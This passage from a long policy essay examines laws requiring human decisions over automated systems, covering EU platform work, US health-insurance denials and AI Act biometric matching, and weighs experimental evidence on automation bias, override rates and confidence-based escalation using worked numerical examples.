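Legislators added this exclusion after the draft went to parliament for an opinion. Dagnino calls the choice pragmatic, because screening candidates is one of the main uses of AI in employment and early practice often involves no person. But a candidate loses the job whether the rejection comes in the first round or the last. Dagnino asks whether an employer could let software cut the field to two people and then have a manager choose between them on the software's recommendation. The article also uses two different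 Italian terms for a "final" decision, and an employer might exploit the difference as a loophole outside recruitment.

### Platform workers' accounts

A delivery rider can lose their livelihood without being formally dismissed, because the app can stop offering them work. Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, therefore covers accounts as well as contracts. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate either, and any other decision that causes equivalent harm to a platform worker. The rule protects self-employed riders as well as employees. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

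The directive focuses on the decision-maker's position more than on particular evidence. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the authority to override the system, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. The platform must give the rider written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The rider can then ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the rider's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Fines can reach the GDPR's maximum.

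Each country decides what other consequences follow a breach. Italy's draft decree of July 2026, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro*, would void a decision unless a human alone had made it. It would also give workers a written explanation within 15 days of asking. NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l'algoritmo* (2026) likewise describes restricting or closing an account as a decision for a person.

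"Exclusively by a human being" could mean that software may not even recommend a suspension. A more practical reading is that software may flag an account, but a person must make up their own mind about whether to suspend it. Even this reading requires more than the kind of symbolic review at issue in the Uber case.

The rule has no exception for urgent cases. If a passenger reports an assault at two in the morning, the platform can't have software suspend the driver, even just until the office opens. It needs someone on duty who can review the report and act. A platform that relied on calibrated escalation would have staffed its nights for the doubtful cases, but under the directive it needs enough people to handle every suspension.

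### Denials of health coverage

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Software can compare a doctor's request with clinical guidelines in seconds. Three state laws restrict its use in denying coverage.

| | California, SB 1120 | Texas, SB 815 | Arizona, HB 2175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
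| Decisions covered | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | Finding that care is not medically necessary or appropriate, or is experimental | Denying a claim or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity |
| Who must decide | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | A person, within a process that a physician directs | The insurer's medical director |
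| Limit on the machine | It may not deny, delay or modify care or replace the professional's judgment | It may not make the adverse decision "wholly or partly" | The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source |

The laws differ in how much the reviewer may use the software's recommendation. In Arizona, the medical director can read a recommendation to refuse a scan but must review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgment. California requires the professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Texas is the strictest. If a physician refuses a scan mainly because software rated it unnecessary, the software has arguably made part of the decision. A Texas insurer would be safer if the physician never saw the software's tentative refusal. Software there may still do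 administrative work and detect fraud.

None of the three laws expressly prohibits automated approvals. In Texas and Arizona, the restrictions apply only to adverse decisions. California's SB 1120 is less clear. One sentence prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care but does not cover approvals. The next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, which could include an approval. But that sentence refers to an older provision about who may deny or modify a request, so the better reading is that an insurer may approve care automatically.

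The words "modify" and "delay" make the California rule broader than a ban on refusals. If a doctor requests 20 sessions of physiotherapy, approving only 12 is a partial refusal, so a professional must decide. The word "delay" also creates a problem for calibrated escalation. Suppose the software approves most requests at once but sends doubtful ones to a queue that takes several days. A patient whose treatment starts late because of a low confidence score might see this as a delay caused by software, while the insurer could reply that the law requires waiting for a professional.

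State regulators enforce these laws. A health plan that wilfully breaches California's rule commits a crime, and the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an insurer's use of automated decisions at any time. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their staff's medical costs themselves, which leaves many American workers without protection under any of the three laws.

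Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's medical history and needs. His argument is close to Binns's idea of individual justice. Public concern about human reviewers also contributed to the legislation, after journalists reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials in batches. A law that required only a doctor's signature would not prevent this. California and Arizona responded to that risk by requiring doctors to consider the individual case, but doctors can do so only if insurers give them enough time.

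Medical refusals should also be treated differently because software that refuses a scan overrides the patient's own doctor, who has already judged that the scan is needed, while an approval agrees with that doctor. A rule that reserves refusals for professionals ensures that only another professional can reject the doctor's judgment.

### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Such a system might compare faces in a station with a police watchlist. The people who check the match must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. It applies from 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for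 this kind of high-risk system. A company that breaches those duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

The Act's preamble gives the serious consequences of a false match as the reason for the extra check. Rare errors can add up when a system scans a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, which is about 100 people. Only nine of its roughly 109 matches are correct. A high similarity score doesn't prove that a match is correct, because a stranger may look very like someone on the list.

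If each checker wrongly confirmed 20% of the 100 false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm about four of them. If the second checker saw the first one's answer and simply agreed, 20 innocent people could face police action. The safeguard therefore depends on the requirement that they check "separately". But requiring both to confirm a match also increases the number of true matches missed. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of the true matches, nearly 10% are lost. Double reading of mammograms, in which two radiologists examine the same images, raises similar questions about independence and agreement.

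To limit the burden, the preamble allows the two people to work for different organisations and allows one of them to be the system's operator. A log that automatically records their separate checks may be enough. The Act also allows EU or national law to remove the two-person requirement in police, migration, border and asylum work on the grounds that it is disproportionate. These are among the main uses of remote identification, so the exception could leave the rule covering little.

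Police would still need a person to decide, because other articles of the Act prohibit them from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of a remote identification system. An officer can't lawfully arrest someone just because the software reports a match, however high the score.

### Outcomes and confidence as triggers

Most of these laws require a person's involvement for certain outcomes, whereas calibrated escalation requires it when the system's confidence is low. A refusal at 99% confidence therefore needs a person under an outcome-based rule but not under calibrated escalation. An approval at 60% confidence would be escalated to a person, yet an insurer in Texas or Arizona could issue it automatically without breaching these laws. The biometric rule follows a similar pattern, since two people must check every match before anyone acts on it, but nobody has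 to look at the faces the system failed to match. Article 41 of the Italian decree is the main exception because it also covers favourable decisions.

To illustrate the choice, suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests for treatment and has enough doctors to review 1,000 of them. Assume for simplicity that the doctors correct every error they see and make none of their own.

| Machine's proposed answer | Requests | Errors | Outcome trigger | Confidence trigger |
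|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident approval | 8,400 | 84 | Automatic | Automatic |
| Doubtful approval | 600 | 90 | Automatic | Doctor |
| Doubtful refusal | 400 | 80 | Doctor | Doctor |
| Confident refusal | 600 | 6 | Doctor | Automatic |

The outcome trigger leaves 174 errors, all wrongful approvals. The confidence trigger leaves 90, of which 84 are wrongful approvals and 6 are wrongful refusals. If all errors were equally harmful, the confidence trigger would be clearly better.

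Legislators have good reason to think that they aren't equally harmful. A patient who is wrongly refused cancer treatment may die, while an insurer that wrongly pays for a scan loses money. Suppose that a wrongful refusal does k times as much harm as a wrongful approval. The two triggers leave the same amount of harm when

174 = 84 + 6k

which gives k = 15. The outcome trigger is better if a wrongful refusal is more than 15 times as harmful. That is plausible for cancer treatment but not for a repeat blood test.

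The answer also depends on whether the confidence scores are accurate. In the table, 1% of the confident refusals are wrong. If the true figure were 5%, the confidence trigger would leave 30 wrongful refusals instead of six, and the outcome trigger would be better whenever k was more than three. A legislator who can't check every insurer's calibration may reasonably prefer a rule that doesn't depend on it. A regulator can tell from the file whether a request was refused, but needs a large sample of carefully reviewed cases to tell whether decisions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

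Some wrongful approvals harm the person they appear to favour. Unnecessary surgery carries risks, and a borrower who can't afford a loan may lose the house bought with it. A benefit claimant who is overpaid may have to repay the excess years later. Other approvals harm third parties, such as the passengers of a dangerous driver whose account stays open. When flats or aid packages are limited, approving one household can mean refusing another, as with Huq's undeserving "Elizabeth Taylor".

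Wrongful approvals are also harder to discover. A patient who is refused treatment knows about the refusal and has a reason to complain, although many never do. Someone who is approved by mistake may not notice or may prefer to keep quiet. A law that requires human review only of refusals therefore leaves out the cases where a complaint is least likely.

Supporters of outcome triggers can accept this and add a second trigger. If the insurer also reviewed the 600 doubtful approvals, it would catch another 90 errors, leaving only the 84 confident but wrongful approvals. None of these laws prevents the insurer from doing so, though it would take 1,600 reviews instead of 1,000. It is harder to decide whether the 600 confident refusals deserve the same attention, since doctors would have to read 100 of them to find one mistake, but a supporter of individual justice would say that they do.

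An outcome trigger also gives organisations a reason to prefer outcomes that don't require review. If a doctor's review costs $60 and a blood test costs $50, an insurer saves money by approving the test even when the software considers it unnecessary. That may suit the patient, but the same incentive can work against employees. The software could cut the warehouse worker's shifts from five a week to one, and SB 947 would require no review unless the cut counted as discipline. About four in ten American workers receive their schedules or assignments from automated systems, according to the critical article in the National Law Review. The Platform Work Directive handles this better because its rule covers any decision that does equivalent harm. A rider whose app stopped offering work could argue that a person should have made that decision too, even though the account was still open.

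## Whether required reviewers catch the machine's errors

Laws that require a person to oversee automated decisions assume that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Green reviewed the research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that the great majority of it is evidence against this assumption.

### What Green's 41 policies ask of people

Green sorts the policies by the role they give the person. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the machine's advice. Most of these concern risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. The developers and managers of these scores present human discretion as a protection against mistaken scores. The remaining seven policies require human involvement to be "meaningful".

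A restriction on solely automated decisions changes nothing where a person already makes the final decision, as in most courts and child-welfare offices. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding an official who approves everything. Discretion also helps only if people use it well, and Green cites experiments in which people rejected good advice and followed bad advice. Green also cites a study in which police in London judged three times as many facial-recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

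Measures meant to make human involvement meaningful also have a poor record. In some experiments, explanations of a recommendation increased people's trust in it even when it was wrong, and people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

Green explains these failures with an idea from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An agency usually adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to judge when it has gone wrong, which is harder than deciding the case themselves. The explanation fits predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, better than facts an official can check with a phone call.

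Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame when the system fails. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, even though the investigators had not chosen the system and the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time.

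### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Since Green's article first appeared in 2021, researchers have run larger and more realistic experiments. In many of them, the researchers plant errors so they know exactly which advice a reviewer should reject.

In *EduPanel* (July 2026), experts assessed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors of four points, but only 29% of those of two points. Their doubts also had little effect on their own ratings, which they revised about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) as after a correct one (17%).

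Other work from the same month shows that a different kind of assistance can help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and more than 25% faster. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt. A benefit office's system could likewise help officials check the evidence by showing them both income records side by side.

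Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. In three of the cases, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light resembles the confidence score in calibrated escalation, but it directs the physician's attention within a case, whereas the confidence score determines whether a physician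 sees the case at all.

People who commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice may be harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI suggestion and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong suggestion in 3.9% or 9.0% of cases, depending on the group. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem because the machine raises no alert. That failure is more likely when an official has hundreds of routine files to approve.

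The effects were much larger in a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosis assessed six written cases. One group could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other could consult recommendations that contained errors in three cases. The second group's reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment, or about 28 points lower in the three cases with errors if scores in the other three were unaffected. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the first group. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

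Experience gives reviewers some protection against the machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
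|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The danger is probably smaller in a real clinic than in the experiment, because no hospital would knowingly keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and readers who noticed so many errors would stop trusting it.

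Some researchers doubt that automation bias is as common as these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. But the physicians and radiologists were also experts, and they went badly wrong.

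Effort may be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work.

### Experiments on discrimination

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to stop discrimination. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found some support for this on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI system's, and their lists became fairer as they deliberated more. But these recruiters were choosing candidates, not checking a choice the machine had already made.

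*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people see the machine's choice first. The 528 American participants read five CVs for a job and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from another group, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants who rejected the fifth therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, and without AI advice they favoured each group about equally often. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose a white majority 90% of the time, compared with 9% when it recommended only the others.

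When the recommendations had a milder bias, modelled on real AI systems, participants' choices followed them almost exactly. In some conditions, even people who called the advice poor shifted towards it. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations first seemed to increase selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

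The participants were not professional recruiters. The candidates were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, which makes the result more troubling for per-case review. A manager who approves one shortlist of equally qualified people may have no reason to object to it. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of shortlists, as an audit can.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, is the largest test with professionals and comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had actually performed. One group decided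 alone. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. On their own they had somewhat favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

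Yet these professionals did not always follow the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers can reject much of a machine's good advice and still reproduce its discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

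These results fit those of a 2019 experiment in which Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen gave people descriptions of criminal defendants awaiting trial and asked them to predict what the defendants would do if released. According to *Man and machine* (2026), people who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The scores reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants their influence differed by race.

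### Reviewers at work

Experiments can show what reviewers do when they have time to examine each case, but reviewers in practice may not take that time. At the American insurer Cigna, software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches, apparently without looking at the claims. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and described the process as a way to handle routine claims quickly after patients had received treatment.

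Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the case is weak evidence of how well doctors detect errors. A longer minimum time per file would prevent that abuse but would not guarantee that the doctor noticed anything.

American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, and Green cites evidence from several places that they do so mainly to detain people whom the algorithm would release. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether such overrides improve bail decisions. In their 2023 working paper, a later version of which appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and to react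 less to striking details of a case.

The study measures how well judges predict misconduct before trial. It gives no credit for releasing someone out of mercy, which matters to those who defend human judgment on moral grounds. But a legislator who requires a judge's decision in order to reduce errors should worry about the result. Defendants don't choose their judge, so the average effect of the requirement depends far more on the 90% of judges than on the other 10%.

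The best field evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault had made the county's screening tool show wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts their finding that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know which scores were affected, so they must have been responding to something else in the case.

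That was probably the content of the report and the family's records, which let staff notice when a score made no sense. The official handling the warehouse worker's case could do the same by looking at her payslips. A judge who estimates whether a stranger will commit a crime has no comparable document to check. This difference may explain much of the conflict in the evidence, though no study has tested it across these settings. Other information isn't always enough. The same article cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were *less* likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

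Doctors do not always adopt a machine's views in daily practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance, so the doctors evidently weren't copying it. But nobody planted errors, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have caught any.

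### What an override rate reveals

An agency rarely knows which of its decisions are wrong, but it can easily count how often its officials change them. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six systems, uses this rate to judge whether human oversight is nominal. Green found similar reasoning in European and British guidance, which warns that when officials agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated.

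The override rate combines three things. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct results that they wrongly reverse. Then

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Very different offices can therefore have the same rate. The next table gives invented figures for three offices that each review 10,000 decisions.

| | North office | South office | East office |
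|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 200 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 160 | 100 |
| Correct results reversed | 20 | 42 | 900 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Errors remaining | 40 | 1,482 | 1,200 |

North and South have identical override rates, but South leaves 37 times as many people with a wrong decision. North has an accurate machine and attentive reviewers, while South has a poor machine and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten. East has the most active reviewers of the three, and they triple the number of errors. A rule that required officials to disagree with the machine more often would make East look best.

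Even officials who spot an error may let it pass if overruling the system takes extra work. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined Avola, a system that recommends benefits decisions to caseworkers, who have the final say. A participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that caseworkers might be short of time, and might have to write a report justifying any disagreement with the system to quality-assurance staff.

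Planted errors, which the EDPS checklist also suggests, can separate these explanations, as long as the office stops the wrong decisions before they reach applicants. The office also needs files that the machine decided correctly, to measure wrongful reversals. It can then rearrange the formula to estimate how often the machine is wrong:

e = (override rate − f)/(d − f)

If North's reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors, its 2% override rate implies that the machine is wrong in about 2% of cases. If South's reviewers catch only 10%, the same override rate implies an error rate of about 16%. With 50 planted files in each office, North's reviewers would catch about 45 errors at these rates and South's about five, a difference too large to be chance.

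The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on how to measure the time that AI saves, cites research in which planted defects made detection look better than it was. Obvious mistakes, such as a missing digit in an income figure, would have this effect. An office that overestimates its reviewers' detection rate will also underestimate the machine's error rate. Planted errors should therefore vary in size, since the teaching experts missed most of the small ones. They should also be rare, because people who search for something uncommon overlook it more often. If one file in ten contains a planted error, officials may be more alert than in a normal week.

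*Counting the Bandages* also tested how trust affects checking, though with AI reviewers instead of people. Some reviewers were told, correctly, that 30% of the drafts were defective, while others were told 3%. In the misinformed group, reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. In the informed group, reviewers looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. If people behave similarly, an official who is told that the machine is 97% confident will check less, and an overconfident machine will weaken the review as well as make mistakes.

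Organisations can make the checking harder to skip. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the machine's, and that they give reasons whether they agree or disagree. It also recommends training reviewers on cases with known errors and auditing decisions in which they agreed with the machine. All of this takes time, and the machine saves officials hardly any work if they must decide each file before seeing its answer. An office could therefore do this much more easily for 20,000 doubtful files than for 100,000.

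### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green argues, more radically, that if officials can't reliably correct a bad system, their presence is no reason to permit it. Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight," in which an agency would have to justify a system and win public approval before using it.

Some uses would fail at the outset. Green points to campaigners against predictive policing and police facial recognition, who argue that these tools would be unjust even if they were accurate. In such cases, better reviewers would make matters worse, because an unjust system would become easier to defend.

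For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy tests have shown the algorithm to be. A decision that needs a lot of discretion should stay with people if the algorithm is untrustworthy. A decision that needs little discretion could be left mainly or entirely to a trustworthy algorithm, and Green warns that too much human involvement might then make the decision worse. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

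The agency would also have to test people and the machine together. Green suggests starting with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then repeating the experiment with the officials who would do the job. After adopting the system, the agency would monitor overrides, for example to see whether officials override the machine more often for one racial group. Green found no policy that required such tests before a system went into use.

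The public would then decide whether to accept the agency's case. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses the department's report at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they already do for new regulations, and courts could check whether the agencies had responded to the comments.

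The strongest form of this argument applies to triggers as well as reviewers. A confidence threshold sorts cases within a system someone has already chosen to use, but it is not evidence that the system measures the right thing or that the officials who review escalated cases will correct its mistakes. Someone outside the agency would have to demand evidence of both before the system puts applicants at risk, because afterwards the agency has staff, contracts and a budget that depend on it.

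The proposal also has weaknesses. A council can approve a bad system, especially one that affects benefit claimants, who have little political influence. Existing human procedures face no equivalent test, so a strict burden of proof could keep an office with a 10% error rate from adopting a machine with a 4% one. Green would answer that agencies can reform human decisions in other ways. Public approval also doesn't help the warehouse worker when a well-tested system makes a rare mistake in her case, because she still needs someone who can change the result.

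### Weak reviewers under both designs

A review removes more errors than it adds when e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. Rearranged, the machine's error rate has to satisfy

e > f/(d + f)

The teaching experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of wrong results and 10% of correct ones. If benefit officials disagreed at the same rates and reversed every result they disagreed with, review would reduce errors only where the machine was wrong in more than 18.5% of cases. Officials would probably reverse fewer correct results, because checking an income is less subjective than rating a lesson. The next table uses the earlier example of the office with 100,000 cases, with 800 errors among the 80,000 confident ones and 3,200 among the 20,000 doubtful ones. Reviewers catch 44% of errors throughout, and only the rate at which they reverse correct results changes.

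| Correct results wrongly reversed | Errors with no review | Errors if people review every file | Errors if people review doubtful files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 11,840 | 4,272 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 4,160 | 2,928 |
| 0.2% | 4,000 | 2,432 | 2,626 |

Reviewing every file does the most damage when reviewers are inaccurate, because they can wrongly overturn any of the 79,200 correct decisions in the confident group. This is the strongest factual argument against a duty to review each case. If officials instead approve everything, they overturn no correct decisions but catch no errors, so the office pays for review and still makes the 4,000 errors it would have made without it.

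Escalation limits the damage from reviewers' mistakes but doesn't eliminate it, because people still decide the doubtful cases. At a reversal rate of 10%, even those cases end up with more errors after review than before. They are often the hardest cases, and reviewers may behave differently when they see nothing else. Even a perfect trigger would send most of the difficult files to poor reviewers if nine in ten officials resembled the judges whose overrides made bail decisions worse.

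In the last row of the table, reviewers are careful enough to make full review the better design. Supporters of per-case review can aim for this, and there is some evidence from child-welfare staff in Allegheny County that officials with good information can tell when a score is wrong. But a statute that requires "a person" doesn't guarantee that the person will have the information or the skill. An office would have to test its own officials with planted errors to learn which row describes them.

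## Whether triggers send the right cases to people

Even careful officials can correct only the errors that reach them. In the hypothetical office with 100,000 cases, escalation works well because the machine gets 1% of its 80,000 confident decisions wrong and 16% of its 20,000 doubtful ones. If the office has underestimated the error rate among the confident cases, the extra errors take effect unnoticed.

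### How many confident errors escalation can absorb

Let x be the true error rate among the 80,000 confident cases, and keep everything else in the example fixed. Under escalation nobody reviews those cases, so all 80,000x errors remain. Thirty-minute reviews leave another 1,448 errors among the doubtful cases. The total is

80,000x + 1,448

If officials instead spend six minutes on every file, they miss 75% of the machine's errors and wrongly reverse 0.5% of its correct results. That leaves 60,000x + 400(1 − x) errors among the confident cases and 2,484 among the doubtful ones, which adds up to

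59,600x + 2,884

The two totals are equal when 20,400x = 1,436, so x is about 7%.

| True error rate among confident cases | Errors under escalation | Errors under per-case review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,248 | 3,480 |
| 3% | 3,848 | 4,672 |
| 5% | 5,448 | 5,864 |
| 7% | 7,048 | 7,056 |
| 10% | 9,448 | 8,844 |

The machine could therefore make seven times as many confident errors as the office believes before universal review would leave fewer errors than escalation. This margin is wide, but much of it comes from the weakness of a six-minute review. If the office had enough staff to spend thirty minutes on every file, universal review would do better once the rate of confident errors passed about 1.6%.

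The margin also applies only to the total number of wrong decisions. People in the confident group would do better under six-minute per-case review once x passed about 2%. At 5%, escalation leaves 4,000 of them with a wrong decision, compared with 3,380 under per-case review, although escalation still has the lower total.

### Facts missing from the file

The refusal in the warehouse worker's case, made at 97% confidence, is wrong because her file doesn't show that she left a job in March. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A standard score for acute gastrointestinal bleeding uses nine variables, none of which records whether the patient takes anticoagulants. Doctors consider this too, but a model trained only on those nine variables can't.

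Handing such a case to a person may not be enough. Pugnana and colleagues construct a task in which the right answer depends on two yes-or-no facts. The machine knows one and the expert knows the other, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. A model that receives both facts is always right. The researchers propose that the system ask a person for the missing fact and then decide. If people can answer only a limited number of questions, the system should ask where the answer will reduce the expected error most, which is not always where its confidence is lowest. Some low-confidence cases stay uncertain whatever an expert adds, and a refusal made with 97% confidence may depend on a single date.

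The benefit office could ask every applicant with income from two employers whether either job has ended, which would take far less time than a full review. But to find out which questions matter, it first needs cases in which officials asked them and recorded the answers.

Successful appeals can reveal this kind of failure if the office records which new fact changed the result. An audit reveals it only if the auditor looks beyond the file, because an official who rereads the same tax records will make the same mistake as the machine. Per-case review has this weakness too, since an official with six minutes for each file is unlikely to telephone anyone.

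### Changes after calibration

Suppose the tax authority starts updating its records every quarter instead of every month. More files now contain jobs that have ended, but they look the same as before, so the machine gives the same scores and decides the same share of cases alone. The error rate among confident cases could rise from 1% to 4% without changing the figures managers usually watch. A new type of employment contract is easier to detect because it produces unusual inputs, and a separate check can send those cases to officials.

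Scores can also fail when an organisation applies the same method to a different task. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had language models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as a confidence score. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the score was close to calibrated on school mathematics but nearly useless on medical questions. When all 20 medical answers agreed, they were right only 68% of the time, or 79% for the larger Qwen3-4B, so even a threshold of 100% agreement would have let many wrong answers through.

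The remedy is to check the scores against newly reviewed cases, on a regular schedule and after any change in the law, the form or the data source. Until the results arrive, the office can raise the threshold. Small routine checks are slow to detect a rise in errors. If officials review 25 confident cases a month, they will find no errors in 78% of months when the true error rate is 1%, and in 36% of months when it is 4%.

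### Scores that fail for a subgroup

A score can be right on average but badly wrong for some people. Suppose 2,000 of the 80,000 confident cases concern people who recently changed jobs, and the machine gets 400 of those cases wrong.

| | Recently changed jobs | Everyone else | All confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,000 | 78,000 | 80,000 |
| Errors under escalation | 400 (20%) | 400 (0.5%) | 800 (1%) |
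| Errors after six minutes on every file | 308 (15%) | 688 (0.9%) | 996 (1.2%) |

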